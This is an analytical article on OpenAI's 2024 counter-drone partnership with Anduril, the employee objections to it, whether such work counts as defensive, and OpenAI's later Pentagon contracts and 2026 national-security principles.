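# Reactions to OpenAI's 2024 defense partnership with Anduril

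## The Anduril deal and the staff response

On 4 December 2024 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anduril Industries, a California defense contractor, announced a partnership to improve the systems that protect US and allied forces from drones. Some OpenAI employees objected on an internal forum the same day, and executives answered that the work was defensive. Critics outside the company disputed that answer and asked whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose. They compared the episode to the 2018 staff protests over Google's part in Project Maven, a program of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) that used AI to analyse drone footage. The argument continued after the deal was no longer news. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, and that July it published principles for its national-security work.

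### The two companies

OpenAI began as a nonprofit intended, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan*, to put safeguards ahead of speed in developing and deploying AI. By late 2024 it was selling advanced AI to the general public and had begun to become a more conventional for-profit firm. Its main products are large language models, programs that learn to read, summarise and write by training on large amounts of text.

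Military work was new to OpenAI, whose usage policies had included a general ban on it until January 2024. The Intercept (2024) revealed the change. According to Futurism, OpenAI then announced at the Davos meeting that it would provide the Pentagon with cybersecurity tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with defense contractor Anduril for drone defense systems* describes the Anduril agreement as OpenAI's first defense partnership. Other developers were also moving into defense work. Albon (2024) reported in Military Times that in November the rival AI company Anthropic and the data-analysis contractor Palantir had said they would work with Amazon's cloud business to sell Anthropic's models to defense and intelligence agencies.

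Anduril has been a military supplier from the start. Palmer Luckey, who created the Oculus Rift virtual-reality headset, founded it in 2017 with Trae Stephens, Matt Grimm, Joe Chen and Brian Schimpf, who is its chief executive. They planned to combine low-cost hardware with sophisticated software, as Luckey had done with the headset, in an industry they thought stagnant. US border officials were among the early customers and bought surveillance towers. By August 2024 investors valued the company at $14 billion, and it was raising money to build factories for autonomous weapons.

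Defense against drones is only part of Anduril's business. TurDef's *Anduril Announces Partnership with OpenAI* mentions the Barracuda family of cruise missiles and a prototype unmanned combat aircraft for the US Air Force. Anduril also makes the Bolt-M, a drone that fits in a backpack and carries up to three pounds of explosives. Its operator can pick a target and an angle of attack and leave the rest to the drone. These weapons are the background to one complaint from OpenAI's staff, which was as much about Anduril itself as about the project.

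### Counter-drone systems and Lattice

A counter-unmanned aircraft system, or counter-drone system, uses sensors, software and "effectors" to detect, track and stop hostile drones. An effector is the part that acts on the target, such as a jammer, a gun or another drone. In a Reuters report on the deal, Stone and Jain describe the purpose as finding drones and intercepting them in the air.

In a counter-drone system, radars, cameras and other sensors first detect an object. Software combines their readings into a single track and tries to determine whether the object is a drone, a bird or a friendly aircraft. A person or software must then judge whether it is a threat and choose a response, usually under time pressure and sometimes with many objects in the sky at once. After that decision, an effector jams the drone's signals, rams it or blows it up.

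Anduril sells equipment for most of this chain. TurDef lists its command software, its Pulsar jammers, a small four-rotor interceptor called Anvil, and the Roadrunner-M, a "loitering munition", meaning a weapon that can wait in the air for a target. Anvil finds a drone by computer vision and rams it on the operator's command; a version unveiled in 2023 carries an explosive charge. Albon reported that shortly before the OpenAI announcement, Anduril had disclosed a $250 million contract to deliver 500 Roadrunner systems to an unnamed Pentagon customer. Ames (2025) later announced, in *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*, that Anduril had won a US Army competition for counter-drone fire control, the step that turns a track into an aimed shot.

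Lattice, the software that connects these pieces, combines data from many sensors and directs Anduril's hardware. Oracle (2024), announcing its own partnership with Anduril that September, described Lattice as a platform for "command and control", the military's term for how commanders see what is happening and direct their forces. Lattice also has uses outside drone defense. Anduril ran border surveillance towers on it in 2018, and the Bolt drones, including the armed version, operate on it too. Because the platform has many uses, limits on the use of a language model attached to it have to come from somewhere else.

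When the partnership began, the Pentagon was experimenting with Lattice in the Pacific and the Middle East, according to Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024). That same week, the Pentagon's digital and AI office gave Anduril a three-year, $100 million contract to extend Lattice Mesh, the part that distributes data, to every military service and combatant command. Defense One suggested that the OpenAI deal might be connected to this contract, which was meant to gather and organise very large volumes of battlefield data. The companies did not confirm a connection, but the two deals clearly fit together, since operators who cannot read all the data would need help using it.

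There was little doubt that better drone defense was needed. Albon cited drone attacks on US and allied forces in the Middle East and Ukraine as context for the announcement. The Pentagon had also devoted the second phase of Replicator to counter-drone equipment. Replicator is its program for getting new technology to the services faster than normal purchasing allows.

### What the companies announced

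Anduril said in its announcement, which ASDNews published in full as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*, that the companies would "develop and responsibly deploy" AI for "national security missions". The partnership would focus on counter-drone systems, and the aim was to improve how well these systems "detect, assess and respond to" dangers from the air as they arise.

The announcement describes OpenAI as the maker of "frontier AI models such as" GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4o was then the company's general-purpose model, able to handle images and sound as well as text, and o1 was a newer "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The companies promised to "explore" how leading models could pull together time-sensitive data, reduce the burden on human operators and improve situational awareness, which is an operator's grasp of what is going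 on around them. They did not commit to using either GPT-4o or o1.

An Anduril spokesperson gave Defense One slightly more detail, saying that OpenAI's tools would help turn the data in Lattice into something operators and analysts could use to assess drone threats faster and more accurately. In this description, the model informs a person, who then decides. The announcement allows that reading but does not confirm it, because it lists "respond" alongside "detect" and "assess", and the companies did not specify what part, if any, a model would have in the response.

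The companies committed to training the models on Anduril's library of data on drone threats and on operations against them. The arrangement went beyond selling access to a finished product, since OpenAI's technology would be adapted to a military task using a weapons maker's data. The companies did not say whether this meant adjusting an existing model, which is the usual and cheaper course, or something more extensive. They also did not say who would control the adapted models or whether Anduril could use them for other work.

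The stated purpose was to protect US and allied military personnel. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the announcement that the partnership would help the national security community "understand and responsibly use this technology". Schimpf spoke of "urgent Air Defense capability gaps across the world", a broader field than defense against drones. The threats described in the announcement also went beyond drones to include "legacy manned platforms", meaning older crewed aircraft. The announcement also presented the project as part of a race with China to lead in AI, and warned that the United States could lose the technological edge that had supported its security for decades.

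The companies left out many details of the partnership. Defense One reported that they had not disclosed financial terms, and Albon reported that they had not disclosed whether any funding was attached. They gave no deployment locations or timetable and did not say which allies they had in mind. They promised "robust oversight" and "technically-informed protocols" but did not name an overseer, publish a protocol, or list any forbidden uses. An OpenAI spokesperson told MIT Technology Review, in a statement relayed by Futurism, that the partnership was "consistent with our policies", so readers had to work out its limits from the usage policies. Most of the questions OpenAI's employees asked over the following hours were about these gaps.

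### What employees wrote

That week, The Washington Post reported on messages it had obtained from OpenAI's internal discussion forum. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarised the Post's findings, but it paraphrases the employees' posts where the exact wording might have mattered.

By that account, the posts began on Wednesday, the day of the announcement. Employees asked for more transparency about the deal. Some doubted that OpenAI could confine its technology to defense against drone attacks, and asked how it would prevent use against crewed aircraft or for other military purposes. The question was reasonable, since the announcement itself counted crewed aircraft among the threats. One employee accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer. Another worried about damage to OpenAI's reputation.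 Some employees supported the partnership.

A person could hold one of these complaints without the others. Someone who thinks drone defense is entirely proper may still want to know what prevents a model from being used for other purposes, and an assurance on that point would not satisfy a colleague who objects to Anduril as a partner. Someone could also worry about the company's reputation without thinking the deal is wrong, because it might still look wrong to customers or recruits.

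The number of employees who shared these objections is unknown. Neither The Decoder nor the other coverage of the deal gives a figure for objectors or supporters. The messages are good evidence that particular objections arose quickly inside OpenAI, but poor evidence of the balance of opinion. People who post on a company forum within hours of an announcement are not a representative sample of its workforce, and whoever passed the messages to a newspaper may have chosen among them. The supportive posts in the Post's material count a little against the suspicion that the leak was wholly one-sided, but they do not show what share of employees supported the deal. A signed petition would have been more informative because its signatures could be counted. Employees of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had signed a letter against their company's military work a few months earlier, according to Axios.

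There is little other testimony from inside OpenAI, and none of these accounts names an employee who objected in December 2024. Futurism, drawing on WIRED, reported that the policy change of January 2024 had put off some employees but had never led to open protest, which suggests that some staff were uneasy before the Anduril deal. The same article quotes an anonymous former OpenAI employee as saying that the models would help operators "assess drone threats more quickly and accurately". Defense One attributes the identical sentence to Anduril's spokesperson. The former employee may have been repeating the companies' language, or one of the attributions may be wrong. In either case, the quotation cannot be treated as an independent view from inside OpenAI.

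An employee later objected by name, but to a different agreement. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March 2026 and wrote that she had done so on "principle". According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she was concerned about how the company had gone about its new partnership with the Pentagon. It would be a mistake to interpret the forum posts from fifteen months earlier in light of her resignation.

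### The executives' reply

OpenAI's executives responded quickly to the posts, stressing that the work with Anduril concerned only defensive systems. According to The Decoder's summary, they also argued that it was crucial to provide advanced technology to democratically elected governments, and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI whatever OpenAI did. Altman said the company was "proud to help keep safe the people who risk their lives" for the country's safety.

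The appeal to defense and the appeal to democracy are somewhat in tension. If the partnership is acceptable because it only protects people from attack, the justification depends entirely on the limit to defensive use, and OpenAI would need to show that the limit holds. But if it is acceptable because democracies ought to have the best technology and their rivals will not wait, the limit is hardly needed, since the same reasoning would justify many offensive systems. An employee could accept the deal as a defensive measure and still be alarmed by the argument about democracy.

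Some employees did respond to the wider argument, saying that the United States also supplies weapons to authoritarian allies. This objection has some force because the announcement promised to protect "allied" forces without saying whose. It does not weaken the case for protecting American troops, which was the part Altman chose to speak about.

In their reported reply, the executives described the project's purpose but did not explain how OpenAI would keep its models from being used against crewed aircraft or for other military ends. They may have said more on the forum than the Post or The Decoder reported, but the public record from that week includes no contract clause, technical restriction or right of inspection that would have limited the work to that purpose.

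## Whether counter-drone work is defensive

OpenAI's executives answered the staff by calling the Anduril work defensive, and the company gave the press a similar answer. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the partnership did not involve using OpenAI's technology to develop "systems designed to harm others". Nobody at the company set out the reasoning in full that week, but its statements amount to an argument with three premises:

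1. The system protects people from drones.
2. Helping to stop a drone is not developing a weapon or a system designed to harm others.
3. OpenAI and Anduril can keep the models within that use.

The argument that counter-drone work is defensive requires that the system protect soldiers, that it not be a weapon, and that the model's role stay harmless. All three conditions are necessary because a system can protect soldiers and still be a weapon, and a model that starts in a harmless role can later be used in a different one.

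### Drones and crewed aircraft

The employees who asked about piloted planes could cite other wording in the announcement besides its mention of crewed aircraft. In the text that ASDNews published, Anduril said the aim was protection from "unmanned drones and other aerial devices", but did not explain what the other devices were. It also promised that the models would help "ensure mission success", which is a much wider aim than protection because a mission can be an attack.

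Anduril described the work itself more carefully, saying that both its focus and its training data concerned drones. It mentioned crewed aircraft only when describing the dangers US forces face. Companies often describe a threat more broadly than the product they are selling, so the wording is weak evidence that OpenAI had agreed to help shoot down planes. It seems fair to accept that the system, as announced, was meant to protect people from drones.

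Still, a counter-drone system has to account for crewed aircraft, because its operators must recognise a friendly helicopter to avoid firing at it. A model that helps them assess what is in the sky would therefore probably have to handle data on piloted aircraft, even if the project never went beyond drones. How the operators respond to an enemy plane depends on their orders and the available effectors. The companies published no rule about either, which left the employees' question open.

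### Weapons and their components

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that defensive weapons are still weapons and that a force can position them offensively, depending on the place and the mission.

Bourgeois's objection fits Anduril's products well, since they include the Roadrunner-M munition and the explosive version of Anvil. Anyone who helps operators find targets for these machines is helping a weapon work, in the ordinary sense of "weapon". OpenAI could reply that Bourgeois spoke of harm to "others", and that an interceptor harms nobody when it destroys an unmanned drone. The reply has merit, but it changes the claim, because the work is then acceptable only as long as the targets are machines.

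Sarah Shoker raises a different objection in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*. She led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team for about three years, often gave feedback on its military usage policies, and left in June 2025. Her essay, from late February 2026, responds to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, but its argument about components applies equally to the Anduril deal. She writes that how one reads the usage policies depends on whether "an AI model can be treated in isolation from its larger weapon system". She thinks treating it that way is a mistake, because people and machines in such systems share authority across many steps. She remarks that the trigger is the part that involves AI least. She therefore advises the public to pay attention when a company calls its technology not "offensive" or not "kinetic" (involving physical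 force), as Google did over Project Maven. In her view, such language may be an attempt to quiet critics or a serious misunderstanding of how these weapons work.

Without a limit, this objection would also apply to firms that supply batteries and radios. It needs a measure of how much a component contributes. Two plausible measures are how far the supplier has adapted the component to the military task and how close the component is to the decision to use force. OpenAI's part in the Anduril deal looks substantial by both measures, since the companies planned to train models on counter-drone data so that operators could assess threats faster.

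But Shoker's principle does not show that the work was wrong. If a model has to be judged by the whole system, then a model in a system that only knocks down drones over a barracks should be judged fairly favorably. The judgment depends on what Lattice and its effectors do, and Anduril and its customers know far more about that than OpenAI's staff did.

### The drone-swarm trial

Shoker illustrates her point with a case about directing drones, whereas the Anduril deal was about stopping them. In February, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) revealed that OpenAI had partnered with two defense technology companies in a Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled software for drone swarms, which are groups of drones that act together. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* put the prize money at $100 million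 and named Applied Intuition as the leader of OpenAI's team.

Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's role was to translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. Its technology would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. According to Shoker, OpenAI's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the trial would use the company's open-source models and that any such use would have to comply with its usage policies. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reports that several defense officials worried about building generative AI into weapons platforms and stressed that it should only translate commands and never control how the drones behave.

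The restriction is meaningful because a program that turns speech into instructions has far less influence over a strike than one that picks the target. But the program still conveys a commander's orders to the drones, and a mistranslated order could send them to the wrong place. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) described the contest as part of "AI-enabled weapons development". In 2024 OpenAI could argue both that its models had a limited role and that the whole system was protective. For the swarm trial it could make only the first argument, so its justification depended entirely on judging the component separately from the weapon.

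Using open models also weakened OpenAI's control, because anyone who downloads one can run it on their own hardware, where OpenAI cannot monitor it, update its safeguards or switch it off. Two weeks after the Bloomberg story, OpenAI defended its separate agreement for classified networks in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), partly on the ground that it would keep its models in the cloud. It would not put them on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field, because someone might then use them in autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI has no comparable way to keep an open model off a drone. In the swarm trial, compliance with its policies depended on its partners and the Pentagon.

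The contest seems to have continued. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported in November that the Pentagon had advanced a program called Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which began with an industry challenge on 13 January. The timing and purpose match those of the swarm trial, but the article does not mention OpenAI, and it is unclear whether the company's models are still involved.

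### Who controls the use

In early March 2026, days after OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, Altman told employees at an all-hands meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's expertise on how to apply the technology but did not want its opinion on whether particular military actions were good or bad ideas. NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* attributes this account to a person familiar with the meeting. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Confirms OpenAI Technology Deployment Inside Pentagon Systems* cites a source who attended, who added that operational decisions lay with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, while OpenAI kept the right to design its own safety protocols.

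Altman was speaking about the 2026 Pentagon agreement, and OpenAI's contract with Anduril may have had different terms. But the division he described is a problem for any promise of defensive use. OpenAI can influence how a model responds to a request, for example by training it to refuse or by filtering its output. The military decides what to do with the answer, and that decision mostly determines whether the use is defensive or offensive. A filter might block a request to plan an air strike, but it could not establish whether the soldiers beneath an incoming drone were guarding a hospital or preparing an assault.

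The Pentagon has also tried to reduce how often AI refuses requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported on documents that The Intercept had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. In one of them, amendment P00003 to OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract, the Pentagon sought a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

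OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the clause. Its spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier draft, that the company had rejected the language and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also called the document a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

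The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon asked for one. They do not settle whether OpenAI agreed. A draft released by mistake would explain the denials, and the lawyer's first answer could have been an error, although it is odd that a request for executed contracts produced an unmarked draft. If OpenAI's version is right, the episode counts slightly in its favour, because the company turned down a term its customer wanted. The Anduril deal was a separate arrangement with a private contractor, so the clause should not be assumed to apply to it.

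Evans also restated the company's limits to The Intercept: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons systems and no high-stakes automated decisions. These limits do not restrict OpenAI to defensive work. Whatever OpenAI had promised its staff about the Anduril project, it was not claiming in 2026 that its military work as a whole was defensive.

Outsiders have few ways to check the limits that remain. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), a 27 February amendment to OpenAI's contract contains a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents released for Google and xAI, so OpenAI may have won something that its competitors did not. In the same article, Khlaaf argues that the public should rely on independent assessments because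 companies that report on the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest. In an earlier dispute over the contract's surveillance terms, a former Justice Department lawyer told The Intercept (2026) that OpenAI could clarify them only by releasing the contract. OpenAI would also have to release the contract to clarify any promise about defensive use.

### Four hypothetical cases

None of the following cases describes a known use of OpenAI's models. They separate things that the word "defensive" runs together.

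Suppose a small drone carrying explosives flies towards a military base. A model attached to Lattice summarises the sensor data, an operator confirms that the drone is hostile, and a jammer cuts its radio link. The people on the base survive an attack that might have killed some of them, and nobody on the other side is hurt. All three premises hold in this case, which is probably the sort OpenAI's executives had in mind.

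If the approaching object is instead a bomber with a pilot, the operator works from the same kind of summary but fires a missile that kills the pilot. The people on the base need protection just as much, and most observers would call the shot self-defense, but it becomes harder to claim that the system is not designed to harm others. OpenAI relied on both defenses, with executives stressing protection and Bourgeois denying that the systems were designed to harm. The two go together only while the targets are unmanned, which is why the employees' question about piloted planes mattered so much.

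In another case, an armoured column crosses a border to seize a town, and vehicles in the column jam the defenders' drones. The equipment does exactly what it did over the base, but the people it protects are now the attackers, and protecting them makes the attack easier. This is Khlaaf's point about positioning, and it has precedents. In October 1973, Egypt's army crossed the Suez Canal under the cover of surface-to-air missiles, a defensive weapon by most definitions. The example of the column leaves the premise about protection with much less moral weight. It also casts doubt on the claim that OpenAI can limit its models to defensive use, since no restriction on how a model handles drone data would distinguish the column from the base.

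The last case begins like the first, with a drone approaching a base. This time the model also estimates where the drone took off, and Lattice passes the coordinates to an artillery unit, which kills the drone's crew. A commander could reasonably say that this protects the base better than jamming one drone after another. Armies have long used radar similarly, to trace shells back to the guns that fired them. But the model's output has now helped select human targets. This case most weakens the claim that OpenAI and Anduril can confine the models, because moving from warning to targeting requires no new model and hardly any new data. Sharing the coordinates would also be a normal use of Lattice, which is partly meant for sharing this kind of data.

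### The July 2026 principles

These cases are evidence against a general rule that a company may support defensive operations but must stay out of offensive ones. They are a much weaker objection to the project OpenAI announced in 2024. A distinction can be unclear at the edges and still have clear cases, and jamming an armed drone over a base is about as clear as military cases get. A company with little experience of war had good reason to begin there. The need was urgent, the targets were unmanned, and Anduril's spokesperson described to Defense One a model that informed operators, who then made the decisions. OpenAI could justify this one project without a theory covering every weapon, but only if the project stayed narrow, and the companies never published anything that would let outsiders check whether it did.

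By the summer of 2026 OpenAI had stopped relying on the general rule. In "OpenAI Principles for National Security Partnerships", published on 8 July, it rejected "a categorical distinction between offense and defense" as the basis for its limits. It reasoned, much as Khlaaf did, that people may describe the same capability or operation as offensive or defensive depending on its purpose, context and intended effects. The company does not categorically exclude offensive military operations, but asks whether a use preserves "appropriate human judgment" over force and keeps people legally and morally accountable for the result.

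OpenAI explains that this does not require a human to decide every action a system takes. People must make informed decisions about the conditions of deployment, including the type of target, the area, the duration and the constraints on use. An operator could apparently authorise a battery to engage any drone that entered a certain zone in the next hour. The wording does not limit that permission to drones. OpenAI adds the demanding condition that human judgment be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". It acknowledges that reviewers may defer to a system's output or lack the time to assess it. Both problems can arise in counter-drone work, because operators may have only seconds to respond.

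Uses related to targeting are also "not categorically disallowed". Systems that automate substantial parts of the targeting process, or that bear directly on decisions to use force, require "heightened scrutiny". Reviewers are to consider a system's role in targeting, its proximity to the use of force and whether people can manage it effectively. These criteria partly answer Shoker's objection, because they require OpenAI to look at the weapon system around the model. Jamming the drone over the base would raise little difficulty under them. OpenAI could also support shooting down the bomber, and even shielding the armoured column, if the people in charge exercised appropriate judgment and acted lawfully. The launch-point case would need closer review.

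OpenAI would carry out that review itself. It compares the process to the common law, in which decisions on particular cases gradually clarify general rules. It says it will share the resulting precedents with "the company", subject to legal and security obligations, but does not commit to publishing them.

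## Whether military work fits OpenAI's mission

OpenAI began the July 2026 principles with the mission statement it has used since 2018, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It had the same mission in 2023, when its usage policies banned all military use. An organisation can keep its stated purpose and still move away from it in practice. People call this mission drift when it happens through steps that each look small.

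Critics who accuse OpenAI of drift tend to combine three charges that need different evidence. The first is that OpenAI broke a rule. To show this, a critic needs the rule's wording at the time, a use that it forbade, and some sign that OpenAI allowed that use. The second is that OpenAI changed a rule without enough notice, which depends on when the company changed the rule, when it told people, and when it began acting on the new version. The third is that OpenAI left its founding purpose, which requires a critic to interpret that purpose and argue that the company's conduct works against it. Proving one charge doesn't prove the others, since a company can, for example, abandon its purpose without breaking any rule.

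### The ban and its removal

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It promised to use its influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It also said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. The charter does not mention armies, weapons or democracy.

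OpenAI's rule against military work was in its usage policies. Shoker, who joined OpenAI in 2021, recalls that such work was completely prohibited at the time. By 2023 the list of forbidden uses included "military and warfare", weapons development and high-risk government decisions.

OpenAI would not say how it planned to enforce the ban. In March 2023 an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies US forces with maps and satellite analysis, told a conference that the agency expected tools like ChatGPT to help its analysts. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson answered questions about this with a link to the policy and declined to comment further. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models Despite Ban*, which summarises a WIRED investigation based on unnamed sources, describes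 Pentagon experiments that year with OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the US government in 2023, under Microsoft's own terms.

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI replaced its usage policies, dropping the ban on "military and warfare" but keeping a rule against using its service to harm oneself or others, with developing or using weapons as an example. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported the deletion, which OpenAI had not announced. The company said the rewrite was meant to make the document clearer and more readable. Its spokesperson Niko Felix gave a more specific reason in a later email, saying that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work that fitted its mission, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

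### From the national security statement to the Pentagon contracts

By the autumn of 2024, OpenAI was looking for military customers. Lazzaro (2024), in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, noted that the company had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy software quickly. She called the change a "slippery slope", since OpenAI was now seeking uses it had forbidden a year earlier.

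A week later, on 24 October, OpenAI (2024) published a statement on national security. It said that its Product Policy and National Security teams formally reviewed each potential use, guided by democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. Its examples of possible work included scientific research, logistics, translation, summarising documents, and studying and reducing civilian harm, but not drone defense. When OpenAI announced the Anduril deal six weeks later, Altman connected it to the mission. In the text that ASDNews published, he said OpenAI built AI "to benefit as many people as possible" and supported US-led efforts to make sure the technology upheld democratic values.

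OpenAI's first direct Pentagon contract followed in June 2025. Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reported that it covered prototypes for office work and "frontline warfighting operations". An OpenAI official said that every use had to follow the company's usage policies, which still barred developing or using weapons. The Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million of the $200 million ceiling. The contract database HigherGov lists a value of $1,999,999 and an extension to June 2027. Even the full $200 million would have been about 2 percent of the annual revenue OpenAI then claimed, so the contract mattered more as a way into government work than for its immediate income. The Intercept later obtained paperwork that listed improving "military advantage" and military decision-making among the prototypes' purposes.

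In February 2026 OpenAI made ChatGPT available on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon service for military staff. OpenAI agreed to the Pentagon's request to permit "all lawful uses", according to Albergotti (2026) in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. The company had spent months considering whether its employees would accept this. It supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard safeguards, so the model could still refuse some requests that the contract allowed.

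The 2026 Pentagon agreement, announced on 27 February, extended the work to classified networks. OpenAI published part of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. It also announced three "red lines", on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions. The contract's wording on weapons is narrower than the red line. It bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. For further protection, OpenAI relies on cloud-only deployment, its control of the safety software and the involvement of cleared staff.

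OpenAI also said later changes in law or policy could not loosen the terms, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed. The published extract supports this claim for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites with a date, but it gives no date for the "applicable law" that governs the general permission. On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. It also said the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its services. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

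The July principles, which do not rule out offensive operations, cover this agreement as well as future work. In November OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army secretary two months earlier, as senior counselor for national security modernization. OpenAI said he would advise its partners and explain the needs of security institutions to its own teams. The business professor Gwanhoo Lee saw the hire as a "continuation of their trend" of recruiting senior officials to strengthen government business (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). The retired general Paul Nakasone had joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, before the Anduril deal. These appointments show where OpenAI expects to find customers, but hiring former officials is compatible with almost any view of the mission.

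### Broken rules and short notice

The Pentagon's experiments in 2023 may not have breached OpenAI's ban. Microsoft offered the service under its own terms, and the ban may never have applied to Microsoft's customers. To prove a breach, a critic would need to show that the ban did apply to those customers, or that OpenAI had agreed to enforce it on them and failed to. The Pentagon still had at least one way to use the technology despite a plainly worded ban.

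Critics have a plausible but unproven case that the Anduril project conflicts with OpenAI's rule against destroying property. In January 2024 Felix told The Intercept that the new policy barred using the technology to destroy property, "including by the military". OpenAI repeated the rule in its October statement. A hostile drone is property, and several of Anduril's interceptors work by destroying drones. OpenAI could answer that its model would only inform an operator, or that the rule was meant to prevent harm to others and never protected an attacker's weapon. Either reading is reasonable, but OpenAI did not explain which one it had adopted when it reportedly said the deal was consistent with its policies.

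The charge of poor notice is much better supported. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a major restriction without announcing it and first presented the change as an improvement in readability. The October statement gave the public some warning that military work was coming, but its examples gave little indication of a partnership with a weapons manufacturer. OpenAI has since done better. Altman's *Our principles* (April 2026) promised transparency about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the company held listening sessions with staff for the July principles and brought in David Kris, a national security expert. It attributed the new approach to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and the global threat environment. Yet the principles appeared more than four months after the Pentagon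 agreement they cover, and they did not explain what had become of OpenAI's older rule against developing or using weapons.

In January 2024 Khlaaf told The Intercept that OpenAI's old policy clearly disallowed military work, whereas the new one "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law". She pointed out that much weapons development and warfare is lawful, so a company that checks only for legality may approve unsafe uses. Language models make things up and reproduce biases, and she expected such errors in war to add to civilian casualties. Two years later OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the basic permission in its contract, which supports her reading of the policy, although the red lines and technical safeguards go beyond legality. The contract history doesn't show whether her forecast about casualties was right.

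Shoker complains that usage policies across the industry are vague and change often, which lets a company's leaders "preserve 'optionality'". Vague wording can also come from honest uncertainty about a general-purpose technology. OpenAI defended its 2024 rewrite by saying that "Don't harm others" was easy to grasp and widely relevant. Shoker worked at OpenAI, but she says her essay draws only on public reporting, so her account of the motive is an informed opinion. The effect she describes is easier to see, because the broad rule against harm let OpenAI move from cybersecurity to drone defense without publicly changing its rules again, and outsiders could not tell which projects the rule would have stopped.

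She also doubts that "lawful" is a firm boundary. She notes that American officials have reinterpreted the law before, when memos under George W. Bush justified torture and when the Obama administration left some civilians out of its counts of drone-strike deaths. A company that relies on its customer's view of the law therefore has to trust the customer's lawyers.

### The argument from democratic leadership

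Since October 2024, OpenAI has used much the same argument to show that its military work serves its founding mission, which is to spread the benefits of AGI to everyone. It holds that this mission requires a "democratic vision for AI", because AI can either strengthen freedom and human rights or undermine them, and that democracies should therefore lead in developing it. OpenAI argues that to keep that lead, and to remain democracies, they must be able to defend themselves against states that will use AI without the same restraints. It therefore considers helping them defend themselves part of its mission.

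In July 2026 OpenAI added that "democratic accountability requires democratic capacity," meaning that governments need access to powerful AI to regulate it well.

The argument is partly reasonable. If an authoritarian state used advanced AI to dominate its neighbours, most people would probably not share in the benefits, and a developer that refused all defense work would do nothing to prevent that. But the argument supports defense work in general, and OpenAI has to decide on particular projects. Protecting a hospital's network and choosing targets for a bombing campaign could both count as helping a democracy, but only the first obviously helps humanity as a whole. The charter's duty extends to people in countries that American forces might attack. OpenAI acknowledges that its duty is to all of humanity and that its interests are broader than any one government's, but it has not said how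 it would decide when that duty conflicts with a government's interests.

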